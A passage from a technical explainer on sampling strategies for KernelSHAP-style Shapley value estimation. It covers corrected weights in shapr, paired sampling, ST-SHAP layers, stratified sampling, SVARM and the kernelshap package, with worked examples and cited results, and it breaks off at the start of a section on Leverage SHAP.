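These reductions come from both the new weights and the other changes in the sampler. Paired and Paired c-kernel use identical coalitions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the weights. On the wine data, Paired c-kernel needed 625 coalitions to match the accuracy of Paired with 1,000, and 400 to match Unique with 1,000. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of coalitions, needing 625 instead of 1,000 corresponds to an error about 21% lower at the same number of coalitions. This conversion is rough because 1,000 is almost half of the 2,046 coalitions that can be sampled with 11 features, and the error has to fall faster than the square-root rule predicts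 as the sample approaches the full set.

In the XGBoost experiment, Olsen and Jullum regard a mean absolute error between 0.01 and 0.1 as satisfactory, and the better strategies reached it with about 300 to 500 of the 1,024 coalitions. They compare this error with an average absolute Shapley value of 1.2 to 1.6, which they calculated by dividing the average distance between the prediction and the baseline by ten. This estimate is too low because positive and negative attributions partly cancel in the total, so the errors are even smaller relative to the attributions than the comparison suggests.

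Paired c-kernel's advantage over Paired was largest when the features were strongly correlated, while its advantage over Unique was largest when they were independent.

Replacing the counts with corrected weights helps little when few coalitions are drawn more than once, because a coalition drawn once already has nearly its corrected weight. Consistent with this, the differences between strategies in the XGBoost experiment grew with the budget. With 30 features and the SHAP library's default budget, the smallest and largest coalitions left to random draws have 2 and 28 features. Each coalition of these sizes has an expected count of about 0.43, and only one in five of those drawn is drawn more than once. Repeats are rarer still at the sizes in between, which receive 82% of the random draws. The corrected weights all lie between 1.0 and about 1.23 times the weight of a single draw, so replacing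 the counts changes little. Olsen and Jullum's largest savings come from problems with at most 20 features, and the weights alone will probably save less with 30 or more.

The SHAP library also has less to gain than a plain sampler, because it already enumerates the coalitions most likely to be drawn repeatedly and gives them fixed weights.

### The weights in shapr

The shapr package for R, which Olsen and Jullum help develop, uses the corrected weights by default. According to the changelog by Norsk Regnesentral, the Norwegian research institute behind the package, version 1.0.0 introduced adjusted weights. Version 1.0.4, released in April 2025, added the PySHAP* way of choosing coalitions as an option, off by default. The package also has a Python version, shaprpy.

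The help page *get_extra_comp_args_default* (Jullum, 2025) lists four settings for the weights. The setting "none" keeps the raw counts, "on_N" averages them over coalitions with the same drawing probability, "on_all" uses the plain kernel weight, and "on_all_cond", the default, uses the corrected weight. Jullum and colleagues advise users to leave the corrected weights and paired sampling on.

*shapley setup* (Sellereite, Jullum and Olsen, 2025), the source file that builds the regression, differs from the published formula by using the correction p / (1 − (1 − p)ᴸ) even when the draws are paired. In the example with ten features and 100 coalitions, this has a negligible effect, changing the weight ratio between coalition sizes 1 and 5 by about 0.3%.

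Two similar figures for the savings are easy to confuse. Jullum and colleagues write that the improved method matches standard KernelSHAP with only 5% to 50% of the coalitions, a saving of 50% to 95% over independent draws. Olsen and Jullum's summary gives a reduction of 5% to 50% relative to the SHAP library. A user who switches from the SHAP library's KernelSHAP to shapr can expect the smaller saving at best, particularly because shapr leaves the enumeration off by default.

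### What stays random

Fixed weights do not affect which coalitions the sampler draws. In the four-player game with a budget of 12, equal weights on the random coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3} give (3.73, 2.27, −0.27, 0.27) no matter how often the sampler drew each one. But a run that draws {3, 4} instead of {2, 3} gives (3.45, 2.55, 0, 0). With fixed weights, the two runs differ only because they drew different coalitions.

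An example by Jullum and colleagues shows how large the remaining noise can be. They explain 146 predictions of a model that forecasts daily bike rentals from seven features, using 40 of the 128 coalitions. For one day, the shapr package attributes −550 rentals to the temperature, with an estimated standard deviation of 493. It estimates the standard deviation by bootstrapping, resampling the evaluated coalitions with replacement, refitting the regression each time and measuring how much the attributions vary. By default, with more than five features, shapr adds coalitions until these standard deviations are small compared with the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. In this example it stopped because it reached the limit of 40.

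The figure of 493 may be too high. Aanes points out that an ordinary bootstrap does not account for the finite number of coalitions. Sampling error must be zero once the tool has evaluated every coalition, but the bootstrap still produces some variation.

Aanes also tried a sampler without random counts. It fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance, draws them without replacement and weights them by the inverse of their chance of selection. In two simulation studies on life expectancy data from the World Health Organization, it performed about as well as shapr's corrected weights with paired draws. Since removing the random counts brought no clear improvement, most of the noise left in shapr's estimates probably comes from which coalitions of each size the sampler draws.

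## Paired sampling: drawing each coalition with its complement

Unlike fixed weights, paired sampling changes which coalitions enter the regression, because it also evaluates the complement of every coalition drawn. Covert and Lee proposed pairing for KernelSHAP after analyzing the sources of error in the sampled regression. Their analysis also provided error bars, which KernelSHAP had lacked.

### An unbiased version with more variance

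Covert and Lee's unbiased KernelSHAP uses the exact shares in Â instead of the sampled ones, so sampling error enters only through b̂, the average that depends on the model. The estimate is then a linear function of b̂, so it is correct on average, as b̂ is. By the central limit theorem, the estimate is also roughly normal when the number of draws n is large, with a variance proportional to 1/n.

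In the four-player game with Shapley values (4, 2, 0, 0), the unbiased version has a variance of about 89/n and the ordinary version about 24/n. The noise in the unbiased version grows with the size of v as well as with the surrogate's misfit. For example, if every coalition, including the empty one, has the same value, then no player contributes anything. The ordinary fit returns zeros in this case, but the unbiased version does so only if all players happen to appear in the same number of draws.

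Covert and Lee measured the difference on real models, running each estimator 100 times on 100 predictions per dataset. With 256 samples, the average variance of the unbiased version was 0.0208 on the census income data and 0.2561 on the German credit data, compared with 0.0007 and 0.0002 for the ordinary version. The ordinary version's measured bias was zero to four decimal places on all three datasets. The unbiased version had a measured bias of 0.0002 on the census data and 0.0026 on the credit data, which is the noise to expect from averaging 100 runs.

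They also compared how many samples each estimator needs to reach the same squared error. The table gives each count relative to that of the ordinary version with pairing. The models were ensembles of decision trees, except for a logistic regression on the breast cancer data.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
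| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Ordinary | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The extreme figure for the credit data may come from the baseline. A large constant in v adds noise to the unbiased version, and pairing removes that noise because a coalition and its complement together contain every player exactly once.

Averaged over the four datasets, pairing made the ordinary version nine times faster. Covert and Lee do not state whether this comparison counts a pair as one sample or two, but their pseudocode counts it as one. If the table does the same, the speedup measured in model evaluations is half as large, about 4.5 times on average and only 1.2 times on the breast cancer data.

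### Error bars and a stopping rule

For the unbiased version, a tool can estimate the variance from the spread of the terms that make up b̂. The ordinary version has no simple formula, so Covert and Lee split the run into batches of m draws and fit a separate regression to each batch. The covariance of the batch estimates, multiplied by m/n, approximates the covariance of the final estimate from all n draws. This relies on their assumption that the ordinary version's variance shrinks at a rate of 1/n, and in their experiments the product of variance and sample size did stay roughly constant. The batches reuse coalitions that the tool has already evaluated, so the error bars take almost no extra computation.

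The stopping rule compares the largest standard deviation among the players with the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. Sampling ends when

largest standard deviation < t × (largest attribution − smallest attribution)

where t is a tolerance such as 0.01. Shapr's default rule has the same form. Because the variance falls as 1/n, a tool can also forecast partway through a run how many draws it will need:

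N = ( σ / (t × gap) )²

Here σ is the largest standard deviation scaled to a single draw. In the four-player game, the gap is 4 and σ is about 2.925, which comes from players 1 and 2. With t = 0.01, the forecast is about 5,350 independent draws, although the game has only 14 coalitions to sample. A tool that stores computed values would need only 14 evaluations, and the other draws would even out the counts. In Covert and Lee's tests, the forecasts tended to be too high at first, then settled around the true number.

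Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, later proved the 1/n rate for the ordinary version. They show that for any game that is not additive, the error multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution with covariance

J⁻¹ I J⁻¹

Here J is the average of the outer products of the masks, after the efficiency constraint has eliminated one player. I is the same average with each term multiplied by the squared gap between v and the additive surrogate at that coalition. The formula quantifies the claim that runs differ only because the surrogate does not fit v, and it gives the 24/n above. Mayer and Wüthrich tested it on a four-player game with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size, and the predicted standard deviations were already accurate at 256 draws. A tool can estimate both matrices from its own sample, so it can attach confidence intervals without fitting batches.

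They also conclude that ordinary KernelSHAP is not strictly unbiased, because any finite sample has some chance of containing too few different coalitions to determine the attributions, and then there is no single estimate to average. With a realistic budget, that chance is tiny.

### Why the errors of complements cancel

The two unstable fits from the section on the SHAP library were (2, 0, 0, 4), which came from the coalitions {1}, {2} and {3}, and (6, 4, 0, −4), which came from their complements. A paired sampler that draws {1}, {2} and {3} evaluates all six coalitions.

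Each pair gives two equations for the same player. Coalition {1} gives φ₁ = 2. Its complement {2, 3, 4} gives φ₂ + φ₃ + φ₄ = 0, so φ₁ = 6 because the total is 6. Least squares with equal weights gives the midpoint, 4. For player 2 the two equations give 0 and 4, with midpoint 2. For player 3 both give 0. The constraint on the total leaves 0 for player 4, so the fit returns exactly (4, 2, 0, 0).

The eight coalitions where the surrogate is too high by 2 form four complementary pairs. The excess at {1} lowers player 1's estimate, and the equal excess at {2, 3, 4} raises it.

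In the Shapley formula for any game, the values of a coalition and its complement have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, so only the difference between the two values matters. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) split the value function v into an odd part, which is half that difference, and an even part, which is half the sum. They prove that with paired sampling the regression separates into one fit for each part, and only the odd fit affects the attributions. Without pairing, the even part does not cancel and adds sampling error.

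Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, go further and fit their surrogate, a Gaussian process, only to the half-differences. This halves the number of data points without changing the estimated Shapley values. The method then uses the surrogate's uncertainty to choose the next pair to evaluate.

### Exact up to pairwise effects

In a game with only individual and pairwise effects, the difference between complements is linear in the mask. Write zᵢ = 1 if player i is present and 0 if not. An individual effect a zᵢ contributes a(2zᵢ − 1) to the difference. A joint effect a zᵢzⱼ contributes

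a [ zᵢzⱼ − (1 − zᵢ)(1 − zⱼ) ] = a (zᵢ + zⱼ − 1)

The products cancel, leaving an additive function that the linear surrogate fits perfectly. Once the sampled pairs determine the attributions uniquely, those attributions are exact, and any other set of pairs that determines them gives the same values.

Mayer and Wüthrich state for KernelSHAP that any n − 1 linearly independent coalitions, together with their complements, give the exact Shapley values of such a game. Four players need six evaluations, and thirty players need 58, compared with more than a billion for the full calculation with thirty. They point out that the result also works as a test, because two such sets of pairs can give different answers only if the model contains a joint effect of three or more players.

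The cancellation works only if the two members of a pair have equal weights, which explains two errors in earlier examples. The fit that used all 14 coalitions but gave {1, 3} twice its proper weight left its complement {2, 4} at the normal weight. The SHAP library's fit with a budget of 12 included {1, 2} and {1, 3} without their complements. In both cases, a plain paired sample of six coalitions would have been exact.

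Exactness ends at order three. The product of three players gives

z₁z₂z₃ − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃) = z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 1 − (z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + 2z₁z₂z₃

and the products stay. Take the game that pays 6 when players 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise, with Shapley values (2, 2, 2, 0). If a paired sampler draws {1}, {2} and {3}, all six coalitions are worth 0. For each of these players the two equations give 0 and 6, so the midpoint is 3, and the explanation is (3, 3, 3, −3). If it draws {1}, {2} and {4}, the explanation is (3, 3, 0, 0). The two paired runs disagree about players 3 and 4, and neither is right.

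### PermutationSHAP, the other paired estimator

PermutationSHAP estimates Shapley values without a regression. It draws a random order of the players, adds them one at a time, and records the change in v at each step. Each player's estimate is its average change over many orders. The paired version also runs each order backwards. The coalitions formed in the reversed order are the complements of those formed in the original order, so this method also pairs each coalition with its complement.

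In the four-player game, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 credits player 1 with 2 and player 2 with 4. The reverse order credits player 1 with all 6 and player 2 with nothing, so the average is (4, 2, 0, 0). Reversing an order changes which of any two players comes first, so each receives their joint effect once and the average splits it evenly. The SHAP library's documentation had long stated that paired PermutationSHAP is exact for models with at most pairwise effects, but Mayer and Wüthrich could find no proof, so they supplied one. A single order with its reverse is enough for this exactness. They also prove that PermutationSHAP is unbiased and that its error is asymptotically normal.

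Whether KernelSHAP or PermutationSHAP is more precise depends on the unit of comparison. For a four-player game with an exponential value function, Mayer and Wüthrich compare the variance per draw, where a draw is one pair of coalitions for KernelSHAP and one pair of orders for PermutationSHAP. The variances they list sum to 0.00151 for KernelSHAP and 0.00165 for PermutationSHAP, and they judge the two about equally good. But the KernelSHAP sum covers only three of the four players, since their regression eliminates the last one. Including that player raises the sum to about 0.0022, so PermutationSHAP is more precise per draw. Its advantage is clearer in their ten-player example.

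However, a draw takes more evaluations in PermutationSHAP than in KernelSHAP. Mayer and Wüthrich count two evaluations for a pair of coalitions and 2n for a pair of orders, which is eight with four players and twenty with ten. Per evaluation, the variances for the four-player game are about 0.0044 for KernelSHAP and 0.0132 for PermutationSHAP, so KernelSHAP needs about a third as many evaluations for the same precision. It also needs fewer with ten players.

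PermutationSHAP has an advantage when the players fall into groups that do not interact with each other. Every order then gives each group its correct total, because players outside a group do not affect what its members add. In the game with a value of 6 for players 1, 2 and 3, player 4 gets exactly 0 from every order, whereas the paired regression above gave it −3. Mayer and Wüthrich call this additive recovery. In one of their examples, players 1 and 2 have only a pairwise effect and players 3, 4 and 5 have a complicated joint effect. One order and its reverse returned the exact values for players 1 and 2, −0.8153 and −0.1830. The estimates for the other three were far off, with 1.48 instead of 0.60 for player 4.

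Paired KernelSHAP still gave inexact values for players 1 and 2 with 100 draws. With five players there are only 15 complementary pairs, and 100 draws will usually include all of them. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from randomness in how often each pair is drawn, and the corrected weights from the previous section would remove nearly all of it.

### When pairing helps little

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a paired draw never has more variance than a single draw. However, a paired draw uses two evaluations, so the fair comparison is at an equal number of evaluations, where pairing can have higher variance than single draws.

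The covariance formula shows when. The gap between v and the additive surrogate has an even part and an odd part, like v itself. Let E and O be the average squares of these parts, with every coalition size counting equally. With B evaluations and a large sample, the variance is proportional to (E + O)/B for independent draws and to 2O/B for paired ones. Pairing removes the even part of the misfit, but the odd part now counts double because there are only half as many independent draws. It therefore pays only if E is larger than O. Here is the calculation for three games with four players and a total of 6, counting every draw as an evaluation:

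| Value of a coalition | Variance, independent | Variance, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with player 1, plus 4 with players 1 and 2 | 24/B | 0 |
| 6 with players 1, 2 and 3 together, otherwise 0 | 92/B | 18/B |
| 3 with an odd number of players 1, 2 and 3, otherwise −3 | 147/B | 293/B |

Pairing is not exact in the second game, but it still cuts the variance to a fifth, because most of the misfit from a three-player product is even. In the third game the misfit is entirely odd, and a coalition and its complement always have opposite values, so the second evaluation in each pair adds no information.

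Pairing also doubles the variance of the unbiased version in the third game. Covert and Lee prove that pairing lowers this variance at an equal number of evaluations if a certain matrix, which depends on the game, has no negative eigenvalues. For games where this condition fails, they show that the matrix's diagonal entries are still never negative, and conclude that each player's estimate has lower variance. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the diagonal describes the entries of b̂, and multiplying by A⁻¹ mixes them.

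Models like the third game seem to be rare. Fumagalli and colleagues compared paired and unpaired draws on eight value functions from tabular, text and image models, and paired draws gave lower errors at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 evaluations. Their regressions also included joint effects, so the result does not carry over directly to the plain linear fit, but Covert and Lee's experiments with that fit also favored pairing. Fumagalli and colleagues still warn that pairing is not guaranteed to help, because it halves the number of independent rows in the regression.

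How much error remains after pairing depends on the model. Fumagalli and colleagues estimated how much of each value function's variation comes from joint effects among different numbers of players. Effects involving more than five players were negligible in their tree-based models but substantial in DistilBERT, a language model, and in a vision transformer, an image classifier. Paired runs that explain text or image models are therefore likely to disagree more than the results on tabular data suggest.

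The other difficult case for paired sampling is a very small budget. Under the efficiency constraint, a complement adds no new direction to the regression, so a paired fit needs at least 2(n − 1) evaluations, compared with n − 1 for an unpaired one. With 101 features, as in the largest dataset Fumagalli and colleagues used, that is 200 evaluations against 100. An unpaired fit exists at its minimum budget but is hardly usable, as the (2, 0, 0, 4) above shows.

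With a larger budget, the remaining error comes from joint effects of three or more players. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that a paired linear fit returns the same Shapley estimates as a paired regression with a term for every two players, provided the sample is large enough to determine that regression. Adding pairwise terms to a paired fit therefore does not improve the Shapley estimates, and a richer surrogate has to include third-order effects to do so.

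## Fixing how many coalitions of each size are used: ST-SHAP and stratified sampling

In paired sampling, the number of coalitions of each size that enter the regression is still random, and so is the choice of coalitions. Fixing the numbers in advance removes some of this randomness. ST-SHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP by Kelodjou and colleagues, evaluates every coalition of the smallest and largest sizes. At certain budgets it evaluates no others, so every run gives the same result. Stratified sampling also fixes the number of coalitions of each size, but draws the coalitions within each size at random.

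### How ST-SHAP spends its budget

Kelodjou and colleagues group coalitions into layers. Layer 1 contains coalitions with one player present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on.

Their main example has 15 features and a budget of 1,200. The SHAP library enumerates layers 1 and 2, which leaves 960 evaluations. That would cover all 910 coalitions of layer 3, but the expected count of each is only 0.27, below the library's threshold of one. It therefore spreads the 960 evaluations over layers 3 to 7. ST-SHAP drops this condition and fills each layer that the remaining budget can cover:

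| Layer | Coalitions | SHAP library | ST-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 3 | 910 | 960 across layers 3 to 7 | 910 |
| 4 | 2,730 | | 50 |
| 5 to 7 | 28,886 | | 0 |

Only 50 coalitions can now differ between runs, all from layer 4. Budgets of 30, 240 or 1,150 complete a layer exactly, so with fixed background data every run fits the same regression to the same numbers.

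With many features, these budgets are far apart. Spambase, a dataset for detecting junk email, has 57 features, so filling the first layer takes 114 coalitions, filling the first two takes 3,306, and filling the first three takes 61,826. At the SHAP library's default budget of 2,162, ST-SHAP would fill layer 1 and draw the other 2,048 coalitions at random from the 3,192 in layer 2.

A few leftover evaluations can make the estimates worse, which probably explains Olsen and Jullum's erratic results when they enumerated each size as soon as the budget allowed. If the 50 random coalitions in the example shared all the kernel weight left after enumeration, as under the SHAP library's rule, they would carry 36% of the total, and each would count about 50 times as much as a coalition in layer 3.

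In the four-player game with Shapley values (4, 2, 0, 0), a budget of eight evaluations covers layer 1 and returns the exact values. A ninth evaluation adds one coalition of size 2, which gets 3/11 of the weight under the same rule. The explanation then becomes (3.4, 2.6, −0.6, 0.6) if that coalition is {1, 3}, and (4.6, 1.4, 0.6, −0.6) if it is {2, 4}.

### The stability and fidelity experiments

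Kelodjou and colleagues tested ST-SHAP on eight datasets with 12 to 57 features, two for regression and six for classification. The models were support vector machines, random forests, logistic regressions and small neural networks. They explained ten rows from each dataset 20 times each at every budget. The budgets ranged from 10 to 2,000 and also included those that complete a layer. Each explanation kept only four features with non-zero coefficients. The score was the Jaccard overlap of the 20 feature sets, averaged over the ten rows.

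ST-SHAP scored 1.0 whenever the budget completed a layer, which happens at 26, 182 and 754 coalitions for the 13 features of the Boston housing data. It was also more stable than the SHAP library at budgets close to these, and on the dry bean data it was generally more stable at the other budgets too. For the dry bean row on which the library scored 0.74, ST-SHAP would complete layer 2 at 272 coalitions and choose the same four features every time.

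The perfect scores follow from the design, since a deterministic fit gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so the real evidence is the results at other budgets. Those results also depend on the four-feature limit, because the overlap compares only the sets of non-zero coefficients. Without the limit, nearly every feature would have a non-zero coefficient and any method would score close to 1. The score therefore partly reflects how easily small changes alter which features are selected (see the section on Lasso).

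To check whether the added stability reduced fidelity, Kelodjou and colleagues compared the surrogate's outputs with the model's, using R² for regression and accuracy for classification. ST-SHAP did about as well as the library overall and generally better on Spambase. For both methods, fidelity tended to fall as the budget grew, which the researchers attribute to the more varied coalitions in the higher layers. But they measured fidelity on the same coalitions used for the fit, so an explanation based only on layer 1 was never tested on coalitions from other layers.

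Comparing the attributions with the exact Shapley values is a better test. On the datasets where this was feasible, the two methods performed similarly overall. ST-SHAP ranked the features less accurately than the library for the neural network on the dry bean data. The library did worse at small budgets, especially for the SVM on the same data.

### A perfectly stable wrong answer

The example game has four players and a value of 1 if players 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and 0 otherwise. It is the three-player game from earlier sections with a fourth player added and the payoff reduced from 6 to 1. Its Shapley values are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). With a budget of eight, ST-SHAP evaluates all coalitions of sizes 1 and 3.

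Kelodjou and colleagues prove a formula for the attributions from a complete first layer. Each player starts with the average of two numbers, which are the value it adds when it joins the empty coalition and the value lost when it leaves the full one:

aᵢ = ½ [ v({i}) − v(none) + v(all players) − v(all except i) ]

The method then adds the same amount to every player's attribution so that the attributions sum to v(all players) − v(none). In the example, players 1, 2 and 3 each add 0 alone, and removing any one of them from the full coalition lowers the value by 1, so they each start with 0.5. Player 4 starts with 0. These sum to 1.5 instead of 1, so the method subtracts 0.5/4 = 0.125 from each. The explanation is (0.375, 0.375, 0.375, −0.125) on every run.

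Every measure of stability is perfect here, yet player 4, which has no effect on the game, gets a negative share. Fidelity on the fitted coalitions does not reveal the problem either, since the squared errors over the eight coalitions add up to 1.625 for the wrong explanation and 1.667 for the true Shapley values. The wrong explanation's total cannot be larger, because the regression minimises this sum.

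Adding layers reduces the bias slowly. Suppose there are 15 features and the value is 1 only when five particular features are all present. The kernel-weighted fit on complete layers gives:

| Layers completed | Budget | Each of the five features | Each of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 1 and 2 | 240 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| 1 to 3 | 1,150 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| all | 32,766 | 0.20 | 0 |

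At 1,150 coalitions, the five features still get about 1.5 times their true values. The library's sampler would give answers that vary between runs, but its errors shrink toward zero as the budget grows because it also draws from the middle layers. A user who reruns ST-SHAP to check the result sees no sign of error.

### First-layer attributions as a method of their own

Kelodjou and colleagues argue that the first-layer attributions are worth using even if they don't match the Shapley values. They prove that the formula satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency, three of Shapley's four properties. It therefore belongs to the family that game theorists call LES (linear, efficient and symmetric) values, which also includes the Shapley value.

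The formula lacks the fourth property because it can give a nonzero value to a player that never changes the outcome, such as player 4 in the example above. This is a serious gap for explanations, since users often want to know whether a model uses a feature at all.

The researchers' other argument is that the results are close to the Shapley values in practice. They compared the two on five datasets with three kinds of model. An R² of 1 means that the attributions agree exactly, and an R² of 0 means that the first layer does no better than giving every feature the same value. These are the averages over the rows they explained:

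| Dataset | SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Movie | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Adult (census income) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Dry bean | −0.07 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Credit card default | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The credit card figures cover only ten rows because the exact calculation was slow. The median for the SVM on the dry bean data is 0.51, so a minority of badly explained rows pulls the average down. The rankings are more accurate than the amounts, with average Kendall correlations between 0.64 and 1.0. The first layer's clear advantage is speed. For the SVM on the dry bean data, an explanation took 0.03 seconds with the first layer, 0.28 seconds with KernelSHAP at a budget of 2,000 and 7.4 seconds with the exact calculation.

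Herren and colleagues showed that the first layer is exact when a model has nothing beyond pairwise effects, so larger joint effects probably matter little on the Boston and Movie data, given the high scores there. A user can't tell from stable output whether larger joint effects matter, but Mayer and Wüthrich's test for them works here too. The user compares the attributions before and after adding layer 2, which takes n(n − 1) extra evaluations.

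### Why quotas for each size reduce variance

Stratified sampling uses coalitions of every size. It divides a population into groups of similar members, called strata, and samples from each group. Here the strata are the coalition sizes, because player i's Shapley value is the plain average, over the sizes 0 to n − 1, of its mean marginal contribution to coalitions of that size. When a sampler draws joining orders at random, the size of the coalition that the player joins is also random. Some runs then include too many large coalitions and others too few, which adds to the variance caused by differences among coalitions of the same size. Fixing the number of samples for each size removes this extra variance.

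In the four-player game where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains players 1, 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise, player 1 adds 0 to coalitions of sizes 0 and 1 and adds 1 to the coalition of size 3. Its contribution varies only at size 2, where it adds 1 to {2, 3} but nothing to {2, 4} or {3, 4}. The variance of one randomly drawn marginal contribution is 2/9, and three quarters of it comes from differences between sizes.

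The variance that remains depends on how the samples are divided. Kolpaczki, Haselbeck and Hüllermeier (2024), in *How Much Can Stratification Improve the Approximation of Shapley Values?*, write it out for one player's estimate as

variance = (1/n²) × the sum over sizes k of σₖ² / mₖ

where σₖ² is the variance of the marginal contributions to coalitions of size k and mₖ is the number of samples for that size. For a given total, the variance is smallest when mₖ is proportional to σₖ, a rule that statisticians call Neyman allocation. Sizes at which the player's contribution varies a lot get more samples, and sizes at which it is constant need only one. For player 1 and a large number m of samples, the choices compare as follows:

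| Division of m samples | Variance of player 1's estimate |
|---|---|
| Random joining orders | 0.222/m |
| Equal quotas for sizes 0 to 3 | 0.056/m |
| Quotas proportional to (k + 1)^(2/3) | 0.048/m |
| Nearly all samples on size 2 | 0.014/m |

The third row gives the rule from Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*. According to *SVARM-IQ* (2024), a paper on estimating joint effects, they were the first to propose stratification for the Shapley value. They assume that a coalition's value lies between two multiples of its size, so a player's marginal contributions can vary more in larger coalitions. They then choose the quotas that minimise an upper bound on the error. They derive this bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true mean when the range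 of the data is known.

Maleki and colleagues conclude that their bound is tighter than the one for unstratified sampling once the sample is large enough, but the last step of their proof is wrong. It requires the sum of (k + 1)^(2/3) over all sizes, raised to the power 3/2, to be at most the sum of the k + 1. With two players, the left side is 4.16 and the right side is 3. Without this step, the stratified bound grows faster with the number of players than a plain Hoeffding bound under the same assumption. The case for stratification therefore depends on the variance formula and on experiments.

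Castro, Gómez and colleagues (2017) combined stratification with optimal allocation in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*. They report gains of around 30% on average, and more than 80% in the best case, over their earlier method based on random joining orders.

Optimal allocation requires the variance for each coalition size, which is unknown before sampling. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes a common two-stage solution that estimates these variances with part of the budget and then divides the rest accordingly. Kolpaczki, Haselbeck and Hüllermeier's Adaptive SVARM does something similar. If the first stage has already given a size more samples than its optimal share, the algorithm leaves that size out and divides the remaining budget among the others.

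Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sampling Approaches to Shapley Value Approximation*, combine Neyman allocation with pairing. They sample differences between the value of a coalition and the value of its complement, and group these differences by coalition size. Each difference takes two evaluations, as a marginal contribution does, but updates the estimate of every player instead of only one.

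These estimators average values directly, and their gains may not carry over to a regression. For example, Aanes's sampler, which fixes the number of coalitions of each size, brought no clear improvement over random paired draws. One likely reason is that an uneven mix of sizes harms a regression less than a plain average.

### Stratified SVARM: one evaluation for every player

Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, use each evaluation to update the estimates for all players, without pairing. They write a player's Shapley value as the average value of coalitions with the player minus the average value of coalitions without it, and split both averages by coalition size. With ten players, sampling the coalition {2, 5} updates the "size 2, present" average for players 2 and 5 and the "size 2, absent" average for the other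 eight.

Their algorithm, Stratified SVARM, first evaluates all coalitions of sizes 1, n − 1 and n. A warm-up phase then gives every remaining average at least one value. With 14 players, these two steps take 97 evaluations. After that, the algorithm repeatedly draws a size at random and then a coalition of that size. The number of coalitions of each size is therefore random, but each size has its own average, so an uneven mix does not distort the estimate.

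Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased. If the variances within each size do not grow with the number of players n, the mean squared error is at most of order log n / (T − n log n), where T is the budget. The corresponding bound for random joining orders is of order n/T.

The researchers tested three artificial games, with 20, 50 and 100 players, and three 14-player games for explaining the output of real models: a sentiment classifier for film reviews, an image classifier and a tree-based model of census income. They averaged the squared error over 100 repetitions. Stratified SVARM clearly beat Covert and Lee's unbiased KernelSHAP on the real models. Stratified SVARM⁺, a version that never draws the same coalition twice, performed about as well as ordinary KernelSHAP on the real models and better on the artificial games. Drawing all coalition sizes with equal probability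 worked as well as the distribution the researchers had derived for their proof.

The difference between the two groups of games probably has to do with joint effects. In a game without any, ordinary KernelSHAP is exact, whereas Stratified SVARM's averages still vary with which other players happened to be present. The artificial games are far from additive, so the regression loses this advantage. Kolpaczki and colleagues suggest another reason, that their method becomes more efficient as the number of players grows. Because the number of averages grows with the square of the number of players, they propose merging several sizes into one stratum for large problems.

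Users don't have to write such estimators themselves. The Python library shapiq, for example, includes one, *StratifiedSamplingSV*.

### The hybrid in the kernelshap package

The R package *kernelshap* applies the idea to the regression itself. With up to eight features, it evaluates every coalition by default. With 9 to 16 features, it enumerates the n(n + 1) coalitions of sizes 1, 2, n − 2 and n − 1, and covers the rest of the kernel weight with paired random draws. With more than 16 features, it enumerates only the 2n coalitions of sizes 1 and n − 1. Users can change the number of enumerated sizes, but sampling without any enumeration is "strictly worse", according to the package's documentation.

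The sampling proceeds in rounds of 2n coalitions. Each round combines new random draws with the stored results for the enumerated coalitions, weighting each part by its share of the kernel weight. The package stops when it meets Covert and Lee's convergence rule with a tolerance of 0.005, or after 100 rounds. ModelOriented, which publishes the package, writes in its change log that the design combines the efficiency of the SHAP library's enumeration with this convergence check. A later entry records a fix for a bug in the kernel weights, so results from older versions may differ.

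With ten features, the 110 enumerated coalitions hold 61% of the kernel weight, so only the other 39% depends on random draws. Unlike ST-SHAP, the hybrid samples all the remaining sizes, so in the game worth 1 with five of fifteen players, its estimates approach the true 0.20 and 0 as the number of rounds grows. The estimates vary somewhat between runs, and the package reports this variation as standard errors.

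For small problems, sampling can take more evaluations than computing the exact answer. With ten features, 100 rounds add 2,000 evaluations to the first 110, whereas the complete set has only 1,022 coalitions. If an explanation with nine or ten features converges slowly, it is better to use the exact calculation, which removes both the bias and the variance from coalition sampling.

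## Leverage SHAP and the error bounds for sampled regressions

The SHAP library and the *kernelshap* package sample the coalitions they do not enumerate in proportion to the Shapley kernel. This is convenient because the kernel already sets the weights of the exact regression, but it is only a heuristic. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) instead use a rule from numerical linear algebra that samples each row of a regression according to its leverage score, which measures how much the row can influence the fit. They call the method Leverage SHAP and prove a bound on its error at a finite budget. KernelSHAP had no such bound at the time, because the variance results of Covert and Lee and of Mayer and Wüthrich apply only to large samples.

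### Leverage scores in a small regression

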